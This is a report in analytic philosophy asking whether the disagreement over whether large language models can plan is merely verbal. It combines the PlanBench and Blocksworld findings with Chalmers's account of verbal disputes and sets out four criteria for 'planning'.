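# Is the Dispute over Whether Language Models Can Plan Merely Verbal?

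## The disagreement and the background needed to follow it

Large language models are computer programs that write text by continuing the text they receive. Companies train them on trillions of words, and people use them to answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. Since 2022, researchers have disagreed about whether these models can plan, which roughly means working out a series of actions that leads from a given situation to a goal. They disagree even though both sides accept many of the same test results.

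The best-known case against language models' ability to plan comes from Subbarao Kambhampati, a specialist in planning algorithms at Arizona State University, and his group. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), first titled *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan*, presented a set of test problems on which the models did badly. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) claimed more precisely that language models cannot plan, or check plans, by themselves. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) found no compelling reason to believe that they plan "as normally understood".

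On the other side, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote in the May 2026 version of *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* that the question "can LLMs plan?" is settling in the models' favor. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had solved more of their test tasks than a competition-winning conventional planning program that Corrêa and Seipp had helped write.

Better models are surely part of the explanation, since Kambhampati's group was testing GPT-4 and its contemporaries, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came about two years later. But if that were the whole explanation, the skeptics would have changed their minds by now. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) includes interviews with Kambhampati and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, about reasoning rather than planning specifically. Nobody denied that the newest models produce accurate results, and Kambhampati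 spoke of "wondrous times". He still thinks the models work by approximate retrieval, recombining material that resembles their training data, while Bubeck thinks OpenAI's model reasons like a human.

In this report, a skeptic is someone who denies that language models plan, and an optimist is someone who affirms it. Neither label is clear without a date and a specified sense of "planning". In 2024, for instance, Kambhampati's group was skeptical about a model working alone but quite hopeful about the same model as part of a larger system.

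### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) describes the basic training task as next-token prediction, in which the model computes a probability for every token that could come next in a text. After "put the red block on the", a trained model might give "table" a high probability and "sadly" a very low one. To generate text, a program picks a likely token, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text.

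One such run is called a forward pass. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and sends the lists through a stack of layers, each of which updates a token's numbers using the tokens around it. The pass produces probabilities for only one next token, so even a plan of four short actions takes a few dozen passes. The numbers inside the layers, called activations, never appear in the text. Some researchers look for planning in the activations, and *Where's the Plan?* (2026) calls planning that happens entirely within them "latent planning".

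For a text of a given length, a forward pass takes about the same computation whether the question is easy or hard. Kambhampati and colleagues took this as a reason to doubt that a system that spends constant time on each token could be doing principled reasoning on its own. The natural reply is that a model can spend more tokens on a harder question. They anticipated this and answered in a footnote that step-by-step prompts, or training on step-by-step data, change the original prompt or training. Whether that answer is fair depends largely on what "on its own" is meant to cover.

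Developers have since trained models to produce the extra tokens themselves. Training now has two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text and code. Post-training then adapts the model for use, typically with example conversations and human rankings of answers. For reasoning models, developers also use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior led to a rewarded answer. Mathematics and code suit this method because a program can check the answers.

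Reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, write text before their final answer. This text is called a "chain of thought" or "trace", and its tokens are called reasoning tokens. They go back into the model's input like any other tokens, so a model that writes 10,000 of them has run 10,000 forward passes before it states the first action of its plan. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens.

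Describing a language model as a next-token predictor doesn't show whether it can plan. Concluding from this description alone that it can't is an example of what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. Post-training gives a model objectives other than prediction, and the objective that shaped a system doesn't fully describe what the system does. People have to study the trained models to find out whether they plan.

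### Planning tasks, plans and validators

Both camps run most of their tests in a format from automated planning, a branch of AI decades older than language models. Classical planning assumes that only the agent's actions change the world, that each action has a predictable result, and that the planner knows the full state. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) lists these among the standard assumptions. A planning task consists of an initial state, a goal, and a set of actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which hold afterward.

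*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) defines a task as a tuple $\Pi = \langle S, A, \gamma, s_0, G \rangle$. $S$ is the set of possible states, $A$ the set of actions, $s_0$ the initial state and $G$ the set of states that satisfy the goal. The partial function $\gamma$ takes a state and an action and returns the next state, but has no value if the action's preconditions fail. An action $a$ is applicable in a state $s$ if $\gamma(s, a)$ has a value. A sequence of $T$ actions starting from $s_0$ is executable if each action is applicable in the state reached when its turn comes. An executable sequence is a valid plan if its final state, $s_T$, belongs to $G$.

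The standard notation for such tasks is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which dates from 1998. A PDDL task consists of two files. The domain file defines the types of object, the properties objects can have and the available actions. The problem file gives the particular objects, the initial state and the goal.

Blocksworld is the usual toy domain. A hand moves blocks one at a time between a table and stacks of blocks, using four actions: pick up a block from the table, put a block down on the table, stack a block on another, and unstack a block from another. In PDDL, the first of these looks like this:

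```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (and (clear ?x) (ontable ?x) (handempty))
  :effect (and (holding ?x)
               (not (clear ?x)) (not (ontable ?x)) (not (handempty))))
```

A block is clear if no other block is on top of it and the hand is not holding it. The hand can pick up a block only if the block is clear and on the table and the hand is empty.

Suppose that block A is on block B, block B is on the table, and the goal is to have B on A. Four actions do it:

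| Action | Preconditions | State afterward |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | A on B, B on the table, A clear, hand empty |
| Unstack A from B | A on B, A clear, hand empty | Hand holding A, B on the table, B clear |
| Put down A | Hand holding A | A and B on the table, both clear, hand empty |
| Pick up B | B clear, B on the table, hand empty | Hand holding B, A on the table, A clear |
| Stack B on A | Hand holding B, A clear | B on A, A on the table, B clear, hand empty |

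Every action's preconditions hold in the row above it, and the last state satisfies the goal, so the plan is valid.

A shorter plan is to pick up B and stack it on A. This plan fails at the first action. B is on the table and the hand is empty, but the third precondition, `clear(B)`, does not hold because A is on B. A hurried reader might miss the error because the plan mentions the right blocks and ends with the right move.

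A plan validator is a program that does this check automatically. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) used one in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* because human judges tend to give the benefit of the doubt to a plan that sounds plausible, even when nobody could execute it. These skeptics and the more optimistic Corrêa and colleagues (2026) used the same validator, VAL.

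A valid plan can be longer than necessary. In the sample that Valmeekam and colleagues published with *PlanBench*, GPT-4 used six actions to solve a problem that needs four, moving one block unnecessarily, and the benchmark counted the answer as a success. Validity also doesn't depend on the names used in a task. Obfuscation replaces "pick-up", "clear" and the other names with random strings throughout the task, but the same sequences of actions remain valid under their new names.

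A validator also has no information about where a plan came from. It would accept the four actions in the table whether a program had generated them at random or copied them from a textbook.

### A model alone and a model with help

In their 2023 experiments, Valmeekam and colleagues also used VAL to give GPT-4 feedback on its plans. On its own, with one worked example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 206 of 600 Blocksworld tasks. The researchers then took 50 of the tasks it had failed and used VAL to identify the errors in each attempt, for up to 15 rounds. GPT-4 reached a valid plan in 41 of the 50, after an average of between three and four rounds.

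Kambhampati's group credits the planning in those 41 cases to the combination of GPT-4 and external programs, not to GPT-4 alone. They call this arrangement an LLM-Modulo framework. The model proposes candidate plans, the programs test them and send back criticisms, and the framework outputs only plans that pass. When a person, rather than a program, corrects the model, Kambhampati credits the person and compares the model to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from the people around it.

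Developers can add more than a verifier to a model. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues distinguish the model itself from prompting strategies, which get it to write out, criticize or revise intermediate text, and from agent architectures, which are control loops that let it call tools and act on an environment. An agent may complete a task because of the model or the software around it, and we can't tell which from the success rate alone.

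This distinction does not resolve the whole dispute, because some optimists also make claims about models without tools. Corrêa and colleagues ran their models without tools and used VAL only to check the final answers. Their claim is about roughly the same thing that Kambhampati and colleagues said could not plan, unless a model that writes thousands of reasoning tokens no longer counts as working "by itself".

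### The argument that the dispute is merely verbal

If a model receives the two-block task above and returns the four actions in the table, an optimist would say that it planned. A skeptic would reply that the sample prompt in *PlanBench* contains the same swap, with a blue block and an orange one, and that the model may simply have retrieved the plan. They agree that the plan is valid, but they seem to disagree about how a model must arrive at a valid plan to count as planning.

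Millière and Buckner warn that researchers who leave words like "reasoning" and "understanding" undefined risk "talking past one another", and "planning" looks like another such word. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues from benchmark scores that "planning" covers two distinct abilities even within classical planning tests. Researchers who look for latent planning in activations mean something different from either.

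A dispute is merely verbal if it arises wholly from disagreement about what a word means, and nothing of concern turns on the word. The argument that the planning dispute is of this kind has three premises:

1. Skeptics and optimists use different criteria for "planning".
2. They agree about the observed behavior of language models.
3. Once the criteria are fixed, so that everyone knows which sense of "planning" is in play, no disagreement is left.

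The first premise is probably the easiest to grant. The second has some support, since both camps trust the same validator, but a person can accept a score and still doubt that it would hold up on larger or less familiar tasks. The argument depends mostly on the third. Approximate retrieval is a hypothesis about how models arrive at their answers, and it is true or false whatever anyone means by "planning". Someone who accepted the first two premises could reject the third for that reason, and would then call the dispute partly verbal and partly factual. The sections that follow test each premise, beginning with what it takes for a dispute to be merely verbal.

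## What makes a dispute merely verbal

William James gave the standard example of a merely verbal dispute in *Pragmatism* (1907). A squirrel clings to a tree trunk while a man walks quickly around the tree. The squirrel moves around the trunk just as fast, so it always faces the man with the trunk between them. James found a group of people arguing about whether the man goes round the squirrel.

James told them that the answer depends on what they mean by "going round". If they mean being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, the man goes round it. If they mean being in front of the squirrel, then on its right, behind it and on its left, he does not, because he is always in front of it. James said that once they make this distinction, "there is no occasion for any farther dispute."

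Everyone in the story agrees about where the man and the squirrel were at each moment, so once James separates the two meanings, there is nothing left to argue about. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), treats this kind of resolution as a central mark of a verbal dispute. It is harder to say what such disputes have in common, especially when nobody can supply definitions as neat as James's.

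### Two definitions that are too narrow

On one common proposal, a dispute over a sentence $S$ is verbal if $S$ is equivalent by definition to $S_1$ for one person and to $S_2$ for the other, and they agree about whether $S_1$ and $S_2$ are true. Chalmers more or less accepts that such disputes are verbal, but he points out that many verbal disputes are not like this. In *Moby-Dick*, Ishmael insists that the whale is a fish, while granting that, unlike other fish, it has lungs and warm blood. He and the biologist Linnaeus need not disagree about whales. They differ over whether "fish" names animals that resemble typical fish on the surface or a kind that matters to biology. But neither of them needs an exact definition of "fish", so there may be no $S_1$ and $S_2$ to compare.

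Another proposal replaces definitions with propositions, which are the claims that people use sentences to make. On this view, a dispute is verbal if $S$ expresses one proposition, $p$, for the person who asserts it and another, $q$, for the person who denies it, and both accept that $p$ is true and $q$ is false. Chalmers objects with what he calls the deferential squirrel case. Suppose both parties use "go round" to mean whatever their community means by it, and the community has one settled meaning. Then one party asserts the same proposition that the other denies, so one of them is wrong. Their dispute is still as pointless as the original one, because they agree about where the man and the squirrel went.

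*Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* (Cohnitz 2020) quotes a more lifelike case from *Verbal Disputes and Substantiveness* (Balcerak Jackson 2014). Fozzy says that more than seven billion people live on Earth. Guido, whose first language is German, says that there are far fewer, because he assumes that the English "billion" means $10^{12}$, as the German "Billion" does. Guido is speaking English and intends to use the word as English speakers do, so he contradicts Fozzy and says something false, even though he has no unusual beliefs about the world's population.

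### Chalmers's account

Chalmers proposes that a dispute over $S$ is broadly verbal when the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression $T$ in $S$, and the dispute arises wholly because of that disagreement. This definition covers Fozzy and Guido, who disagree only about the meaning of "billion". It also covers Ishmael and Linnaeus, since people can disagree about what a word means without being able to define it.

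"In virtue of" means that the disagreement about $T$ explains the dispute rather than merely setting it off. If two people fell out over the meaning of a word and then contradicted each other about everything out of spite, their later quarrels would not be verbal. A rough test is whether reasonable parties would agree about $S$ once they agreed about the meaning of $T$. Chalmers's lecture slides, *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress*, use Pluto and the Kennedy assassination as examples. People who agree on what "planet" means will agree about whether Pluto is one, but people who agree on what "killed" means may still disagree about whether Oswald killed Kennedy.

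Cohnitz objects that the account requires speakers to have at least tacit beliefs about what their words mean. Young children use words competently before they can make judgments about them, so it seems unlikely that every speaker has such beliefs. He would appeal instead to differences in how people are disposed to apply a word, whether or not they have beliefs about it. This correction looks fair, but it does little to weaken the account. The rough check doesn't depend on such beliefs, as Chalmers notes, and the version in his slides allows for parties who just use the word differently.

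The word "wholly" matters more. Suppose Maria and Tom are arguing about the squirrel. Maria uses "go round" in the compass sense and thinks the man walked a full circle, so she says he went round it. Tom uses the phrase in the front-and-back sense and thinks the man turned back halfway. James's distinction would help them, but they would still disagree about how far the man walked. Their dispute is partly verbal, since it arises partly from a disagreement about meaning and partly from one about fact. Chalmers thinks many philosophical disagreements are at least partly verbal.

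Agreement can also be merely verbal. Suppose one person says whales are fish because they live in the sea, and another says so because he defines fish as animals with gills and believes whales have gills. They accept the same sentence, but they disagree about what "fish" means and about the anatomy of whales. Someone who sorts a debate into two camps by which sentences people accept could easily put these two in the same camp.

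A dispute can be wholly verbal without being *merely* verbal, if something important depends on how the word is used. For example, whether a killing counts as murder may depend on what "murder" means, but the answer still matters to the defendant.

These labels apply to disputes between particular people, not to sentences by themselves. James's companions had a verbal dispute over "The man goes round the squirrel". Two other people could have a factual dispute over the same sentence if they agreed that the man went round some animal but disagreed about whether it was a squirrel or a mouse. Anyone who calls a dispute verbal therefore has to specify who is disagreeing and what else they believe.

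### The method of elimination

It is often hard to tell whether two people mean the same thing by a word, so Chalmers offers a test that does not require analyzing meanings. The test for a dispute over a sentence $S$ containing a suspect word $T$ is as follows.

1. Bar the word $T$. To save time, also bar any words that both parties accept as its synonyms or cognates.
2. Look for a sentence $S'$, in the vocabulary that remains, about which the parties disagree nonverbally, and where this disagreement is part of their dispute over $S$.
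3. If there is such a sentence, the original dispute was not wholly verbal, or at least there is a substantive dispute close by. If there is none, the original dispute was wholly verbal, unless the language has run out of relevant words.
4. If the parties disagree about $S'$ but it isn't clear whether that disagreement is verbal, bar the suspect words in $S'$ and repeat.

Suppose two astronomers disagree about whether Pluto is a planet, but are not allowed to use the word "planet". If they agree about Pluto's size, shape and orbit and about what else is out there, it is hard to find anything left for them to disagree about, and the dispute looks wholly verbal.

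They might still disagree about how astronomers should use their terms, though. One may think that astronomers should respect tradition, and the other that they should do whatever is most useful to science. Settling this could settle the argument about Pluto. Chalmers does not count such disagreements as $S'$, because they bear on Pluto only by bearing on what "planet" means or should mean. He calls this connection metalinguistically mediated. If he did count them, almost no dispute would be verbal, since people who disagree about a word usually have some reason for preferring their own usage.

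*Verbal Disputes* suggests that a dispute over $S'$ is part of a dispute over $S$ if agreeing that $S'$ is true would lead the parties to agree that $S$ is true, and agreeing that $S'$ is false would lead them to agree that $S$ is false. This is too strict for some partly verbal disputes. If Maria persuaded Tom that the man had walked the full circle, Tom would still deny that the man went round the squirrel, because he would still be using "go round" in the front-and-back sense. The condition in the slides is only that resolving the dispute over $S'$ would at least partly resolve the dispute over $S$. This fits Maria and Tom better, because settling the man's route would remove one of Tom's two reasons for disagreeing with Maria.

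Chalmers does not claim that the method is mechanical or that it defines "verbal dispute". Someone still has to recognize a nonverbal disagreement when it turns up, and he admits that the method will sometimes turn one up even when the original dispute was wholly verbal. He thinks this does little harm, because the parties end up discussing something real. If the search finds no nonverbal disagreement, how strongly this suggests that the dispute is verbal depends on how thorough the search was.

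### Free will, with the phrase removed

Determinism is roughly the thesis that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. Compatibilists hold that people could have free will even if determinism were true, and incompatibilists deny this. Critics have often suspected that the two sides mean different things by "free will".

For disputes of the form "What is X?", Chalmers has a special version of the method that he calls the subscript gambit. Suppose the compatibilist says that freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and the incompatibilist says that it is the ability to ultimately originate one's choices. The gambit is to bar the word "freedom" and call the first ability freedom₁ and the second freedom₂. The two parties can probably agree that determinism leaves room for freedom₁ and rules out freedom₂. The question is whether they disagree about anything else involving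 these two abilities.

They may disagree about whether moral responsibility requires freedom₂. If so, their disagreement seems real, although they should bar "moral responsibility" and check again. Or they may agree that determinism is compatible with some degree of moral responsibility, but not with the higher degree that would justify retributive punishment. If they also agree about how valuable each kind of freedom is, they seem to have been arguing only about how much responsibility the phrase "free will" implies.

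Chalmers suggests that each diagnosis may fit some actual philosophers. P. F. Strawson and Galen Strawson perhaps disagree about moral responsibility itself, while J. J. C. Smart and Derk Pereboom perhaps agree about it and differ over the phrase. If he is right, whether the free will debate is verbal depends on which philosophers are debating.

### When the vocabulary runs out

Speakers of a language whose only predicate is "tall" could not state any disagreement without that word, but they might still really disagree about someone's height.

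Chalmers thinks that something similar happens in English with a few very basic concepts. A Kantian and a consequentialist may agree about an act's motives and consequences and still disagree about whether it is right. If they can't use the word "right", they will ask whether people ought to do it. If they can't use "ought" or any other moral term either, they can no longer state the disagreement, but that doesn't show that it is verbal. Chalmers says that they have reached bedrock, meaning a substantive dispute over a concept so basic that no more basic terms could clarify it. He would say the same of two people who agree on everything about a mouse's brain and behavior but disagree about whether it is conscious.

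If people could appeal to this exception whenever they disliked the test's result, the test would be worthless. Chalmers says the "bedrock" card "can be played only rarely", and gives "car" as a word for which it is plainly unavailable. If two people agree about everything that can be said about an object without using "car" or its cognates, but still argue about whether it is a car, they are arguing about a word. Anyone who calls a concept bedrock should be able to explain why it is more like "ought" than "car".

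### "But which one is really X?"

Subscripts will not satisfy everyone. Some people may grant everything said about freedom₁ and freedom₂ and still insist on asking whether freedom *itself* is freedom₁ or freedom₂.

Chalmers replies that it is hard to see what could depend on the answer. Linguists can investigate the question if it is about which of the two best fits the way a community uses the word, and psychologists can if it is about which best fits people's ordinary concept. There may well be a correct answer, as there is in the deferential squirrel case. But someone who already knows what each kind of freedom is, who has it and how valuable it is would learn only something about a word or a concept.

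He considers the reply that true beliefs always have some value, including true beliefs about what freedom really is. Someone might offer a prize that pays out only if the man really goes round the squirrel. But the judges could award that prize by finding out how people use "go round". A dispute about the exact position of a particle would normally be pointless too, but if the path of an asteroid heading for Earth depended on that position, studying how people use words wouldn't help.

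The protest is stronger when "really" is about explanation. A biologist who says that whales aren't really fish may mean that a category that excludes whales explains more about animals than one that includes them. That may be true whatever anyone means by "fish". The biologist can also state it without the word, by describing the two categories and saying which explains more, so Chalmers's method would count a disagreement about it as substantive. He recommends asking such questions directly, by specifying the roles that one wants X to play and finding out what can play them.

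### Rival tests

Eli Hirsch's *Physical-Object Ontology, Verbal Disputes, and Common Sense* (2005) uses imaginary communities instead. Hirsch knows someone who says that a drinking glass is a kind of cup, and he disagrees. If a whole community agreed with her but otherwise spoke just like English speakers, their word "cup" would most reasonably be interpreted as covering any vessel designed for drinking, so "A glass is a cup" would be true in their language. In the language of a community that agreed with Hirsch, the same sentence would be false. The dispute is verbal because each side speaks the truth in the language of its own community.

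Interpretation here follows a principle of charity. Other things being equal, the best reading of a language makes its speakers' shared assertions true or at least reasonable. For instance, speakers can't always be mistaken about what is in front of them. A charitable interpreter also has to respect which claims speakers would withdraw. A friend of Hirsch's claims that a ball thrown into the air hits the ground much faster than it was thrown. A community of people who agreed with him would withdraw the claim once they had seen the right experiments, so they were wrong about physics, and the dispute is not verbal. Hirsch thinks most disputes are like this one.

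Chalmers agrees that the test helps with cases of deference, but thinks it misses some verbal disputes. Suppose a man says that Sue lied, because he carelessly assumes that every false statement is a lie. His opponent says she didn't, and the two agree about what she said, what she believed and how bad it was. On reflection he would take his claim back. A whole community of people like him would do the same, so by Hirsch's test they were mistaken and the dispute is not verbal.

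Hirsch appears to accept results of this kind. He discusses a student who says that doing something by accident is the same as doing it by mistake, but who would change her mind if she saw the philosopher J. L. Austin's examples. He calls this a substantive mistake about concepts. Chalmers's classification is more useful to someone who wants to know what Sue did, because no fact about her conduct is in question. But Hirsch's point about retraction is still useful. If an experiment unrelated to usage would make one party back down, the parties were probably disagreeing about more than a word.

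*Merely Verbal Disputes* (Jenkins 2014) defines a merely verbal dispute as one in which two people are sincerely engaged in what looks like a dispute, do not disagree about its subject matter, and only seem to disagree because they use some relevant part of language differently. "Sincerely" excludes actors performing an argument on stage. *Merely verbal disputes and common ground* (Miller 2022) objects that this account provides no way of identifying the subject matter. In Miller's example, a man in a pub says that Bernie Sanders won "the election" with 79.6% of the vote, and someone else at the table replies that it was 69.8%. Both figures are right, because the man is talking about the Alaskan primary and the other speaker about the Hawaiian one. According to Miller, the account gives us no way to tell whether their subject matter is the same election or two elections.

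Miller solves this by looking at the common ground, roughly what both speakers accept for the purposes of the conversation and take each other to accept. The two people in the pub accept both results, but neither notices that the other is stating one of them. An outsider can check whether each party already accepts what the other is trying to say. If so, and neither is trying to make a point about language, the dispute is merely verbal.

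A merely verbal dispute can still be about a good question. Fozzy and Guido were talking past each other, but the size of the world's population is a factual matter. Knoll (2021) argues in *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* that there is no strict logical connection between whether a dispute is merely verbal and whether the question lacks substance, in a sense she adapts from the philosopher Theodore Sider. In that sense, "Is the pope a bachelor?" lacks substance if "bachelor" has two equally good candidate meanings, "unmarried man" and "unmarried man eligible for marriage", that give opposite answers. Two people could still have a factual dispute about it if one of them believed that the pope had a secret wife.

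Cohnitz raises a difficulty for the method of elimination. In an example he takes from Chalmers, a human and a Martian look at two apples on an otherwise bare table. The human counts two objects, and the Martian counts three, because Martians treat the two apples together as a further object. Chalmers suggests that they could agree that there are two "h-objects" and three "m-objects". But suppose the human insists that m-objects don't really exist and the Martian insists that they do, because the two have different basic concepts of existence and neither can acquire the other's. The method would then seem to classify the dispute as substantive, since the disagreement persists and they have no vocabulary more basic than the one they are using. Cohnitz thinks that they are still talking past each other. He calls this a deep conceptual disagreement, and reserves "merely verbal" for the shallow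 kind that disappears, among rational people, once someone distinguishes the meanings.

Chalmers has a partial answer. By his definition, the parties to a bedrock dispute must share the basic concept in question, so the human and the Martian would not be in a bedrock dispute. But his method doesn't show whether the parties share the concept. He concedes that when a dispute can no longer be stated, we need some independent way to tell whether it is verbal or the parties have merely run out of words to state it. Cohnitz's problem is therefore most serious for words like "exist", and much less serious when the parties can state their remaining disagreement in ordinary terms and say what evidence would change their minds.

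Applying the test to language models therefore means comparing the views that a particular skeptic and a particular optimist held at particular dates, with both views restated without "plan" or its cognates. We then check whether the two still disagree about anything whose importance doesn't depend solely on what "planning" means.

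## Four criteria for planning, tested on hard cases

If skeptics and optimists use different criteria for "planning", some cases should satisfy one side's criterion and fail the other's. People in this debate seldom define the word, but what they measure and what they refuse to count usually show which criterion they are using. Four criteria cover most uses of the word.

### Returning a valid plan

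In the outcome sense, a system plans on a task if it returns a valid plan, no matter how it found the plan. Corrêa and colleagues use this sense to score models. Their main measure is coverage, "the number of tasks for which a valid plan is found", and they give each model one attempt per task. They describe a planner as "the algorithm that finds such a plan", without restricting the kind of algorithm.

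Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues use the word "planner" even more loosely. Their "offline planner" is anything that takes a task description and returns, "possibly at random", a list of actions or a claim that no plan exists. A program that guesses is therefore a planner, though probably a poor one. They judge a planner only by its answers and ignore any reasons it gives. They also count a correct report that a task has no solution as a success. The outcome sense doesn't cover this, because there is no valid plan to return.

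### Returning valid plans reliably

A single valid plan could come from luck or memory. In the competence sense, a system plans if it reliably returns valid plans across a range of tasks that includes larger, unfamiliar and obfuscated ones. More exactly, for a class of tasks $C$ and a threshold $r$, the system plans if it returns a valid plan for a task drawn from $C$ with probability at least $r$.

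People who rely on this sense rarely specify $C$ or $r$, and $r$ can't be too high. Corrêa and colleagues gave three strong classical planners 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task, and each solved between 204 and 234 of the 360 tasks. If planning required solving nearly all of them, even these dedicated planners would not count as planning. It makes more sense to set $r$ by comparison with a good classical planner on the same tasks.

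Kambhampati used competence as his criterion when he tested GPT-4 on obfuscated tasks. Standard planning programs have no trouble with changed names, so he took GPT-4's steep drop in performance as a bad sign. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Quanta Magazine that one wants an AI system to "apply an algorithm reliably, regardless of whether you call [it] reasoning or not". The word "algorithm" suggests he also cares how the system works, but a benchmark can measure only its reliability.

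### Comparing courses of action

In the process sense, a system plans if it represents at least two courses of action, represents what would result from each, and compares those results in a way that affects which course it returns.

Of the skeptics' writing, Kambhampati's 2024 essay comes closest to this. GPT-4 had scored better than earlier models, and he wanted to know whether it had become better at approximate retrieval or was "actually doing/searching for plans". He asked whether models can "actually do principled reasoning", not whether they can "fake reasoning" by answering from memory and pattern finding. (The 2023 version, published in Communications of the ACM, said only "actually do reasoning".) He compares this to the interview question about why manhole covers are round. A good answer may have revealed something about a candidate's analytical skills the first time an interviewer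 asked it, but now it mostly reveals that the candidate has studied lists of interview questions.

The essay also divides solving a planning task into two parts. The first is having the relevant knowledge, such as what the actions do and how people usually approach such problems. The second is assembling this knowledge into an executable plan that handles interactions between subgoals, and he calls only this second part planning. Suppose blocks A, B and C are on the table and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. Each subgoal is easy by itself, but B has to go on C first, because it can't be picked up once A is on top of it.

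Kambhampati thinks many optimistic papers mistake having knowledge about planning for assembling that knowledge into a plan. If people ask a model for "wedding plans" that nobody will execute directly, they may not notice that the steps don't fit together. He adds that a model may not need to assemble anything if it has already seen a case much like the current one. The resulting plan might be executable, but he wouldn't credit the model with planning.

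His standard differs slightly from the process sense, though. He allows a hunch to be part of reasoning if the reasoner can establish "from first principles" that it is correct. A system that guessed one plan, simulated it and found that it worked might meet this condition without considering an alternative.

The comparison in the process sense could happen in a model's activations or in its reasoning tokens. But text that looks like a comparison may not be one. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) ask whether the text leads to the solution "in any logically interpretable sense". They describe models that solved mazes well after training on search records from the wrong mazes.

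### Preparing for a later word

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the most explicit definition of the latent sense. A language model that has received $n$ tokens is planning for a word or concept $t$ if it has an internal representation of $t$ that

1. causes it to output $t$ at some position $n + k$, where $k > 1$, and
2. causes it to output a context that licenses $t$, meaning roughly one in which $t$ fits.

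In their main example, a model continues "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant". "An" is right only because of the word that follows it, so a representation of "accountant" that makes the model write "an" meets both conditions. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", by contrast, suppressing a representation of "Austin" might stop the model from writing "Austin", but the model would probably still write "is", so only the first condition holds.

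In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) suppress a representation of a later token and check whether the next token changes, whether at least one token in between changes, and whether the later token disappears from the output. This criterion is close to Hanna and Ameisen's definition but not equivalent, because suppression can change words that were not leading up to the later token.

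### Authors who use more than one sense

Kambhampati asks whether GPT-4 was searching for plans, reports its performance on obfuscated tasks, and then says that nothing in his group's studies showed it could generate "executable plans autonomously". Within a page, he moves from a question about process to claims about competence, and perhaps about outcome.

Optimists do the same. Corrêa and colleagues count valid plans, but they also make a claim about how the models get their answers, writing that strong performance across varied domains "signals genuine reasoning ability rather than simply task memorization". Hanna and Ameisen first describe planning as "reasoning about the steps needed to achieve a goal state", which sounds like the process sense, and then adopt a definition that a model can satisfy by choosing "an" over "a".

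An author who shifts from scores to reasoning may be confusing two meanings, or may be using the scores as evidence of reasoning. The wording alone often doesn't show which.

### The same cases under each criterion

The table applies each sense to seven cases. For systems that don't write text, the latent column treats their steps as the output.

| Case | Outcome | Competence | Process | Latent |
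|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lookup table containing the right Blocksworld plan | Yes | No | No | No |
| A traveler who goes a mile north every day in order to reach the North Pole | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| A traveler who goes a mile north every day and doesn't care about the Pole | Yes, if someone else supplies the goal | No | No | No |
| A program that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 | No task | No task | No | No |
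| A model that always unstacks every block and rebuilds | Yes | Yes, within Blocksworld | No | Unclear |
| A model that writes an outline and follows it | No task | No task | Unclear | Unclear |
| A classical planner | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The lookup table pairs a particular task with a stored plan. It returns nothing useful if someone adds a block or changes the names. It also fails the latent test, even though it stores the whole plan before it outputs the first action. Deleting the last action from the stored plan leaves the earlier ones unchanged, so the last action did not shape them.

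The two travelers take the same steps. If an observer sets the Pole as the goal, both routes are valid, so the outcome sense can't separate them. The latent sense can, because only one traveler has a thought of the Pole that explains the walking. But wanting to reach the Pole doesn't require comparing routes, and this traveler may know that the Pole is north and never have considered anything else. Whether the traveler has any competence depends on what they would do if a lake were in the way or the goal were a town to the east, while the indifferent traveler would keep going north.

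Hanna and Ameisen use the number sequence to show that being able to predict a system's later outputs isn't enough to show that the system plans. Anyone who sees the program can tell that 6 is coming, but if the program just adds two each time, it has no representation of 6 when it prints 2. A slightly different program might store 6 as the number at which to stop. That program would meet their first condition, because changing the stored number to 8 would change how the sequence ends, but not their second, because it would still print 0, 2 and 4 first.

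Gemini often used the unstack-and-rebuild strategy when Corrêa and colleagues tested it on Blocksworld, judging by its reasoning tokens. The strategy works for any number of blocks, because once every block is on the table, the model can build each goal tower from the bottom up. But it can waste many actions. If the goal is to move the top block of a 100-block tower to the table and leave the rest as they are, two actions are enough, while a model that always takes everything apart and rebuilds uses 394. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) defines the optimality gap of a plan $\pi$ as $(|\pi| - C^*)/C^*$, where $|\pi|$ is the plan's length and $C^*$ is the length of the shortest plan. The 394-action plan is valid but has an optimality gap of 196.

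A model that only follows this recipe never compares alternatives, so it doesn't plan in the process sense. Kambhampati might be more generous, because he contrasts reasoning with "approximate shortcuts", and it is easy to prove that this shortcut always works. But he would probably stress that it is narrow. It fails in Sokoban, where an agent pushes boxes around a grid and can't pull them back, so there is no safe way to undo everything and start again.

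It is also unclear whether the recipe involves latent planning. The model may stack B on C because it represents the later step of stacking A on B, or it may just read the goal from the bottom up. Nainani and colleagues label a case "can't say" when the later token already appears in the prompt, as it does here in the goal.

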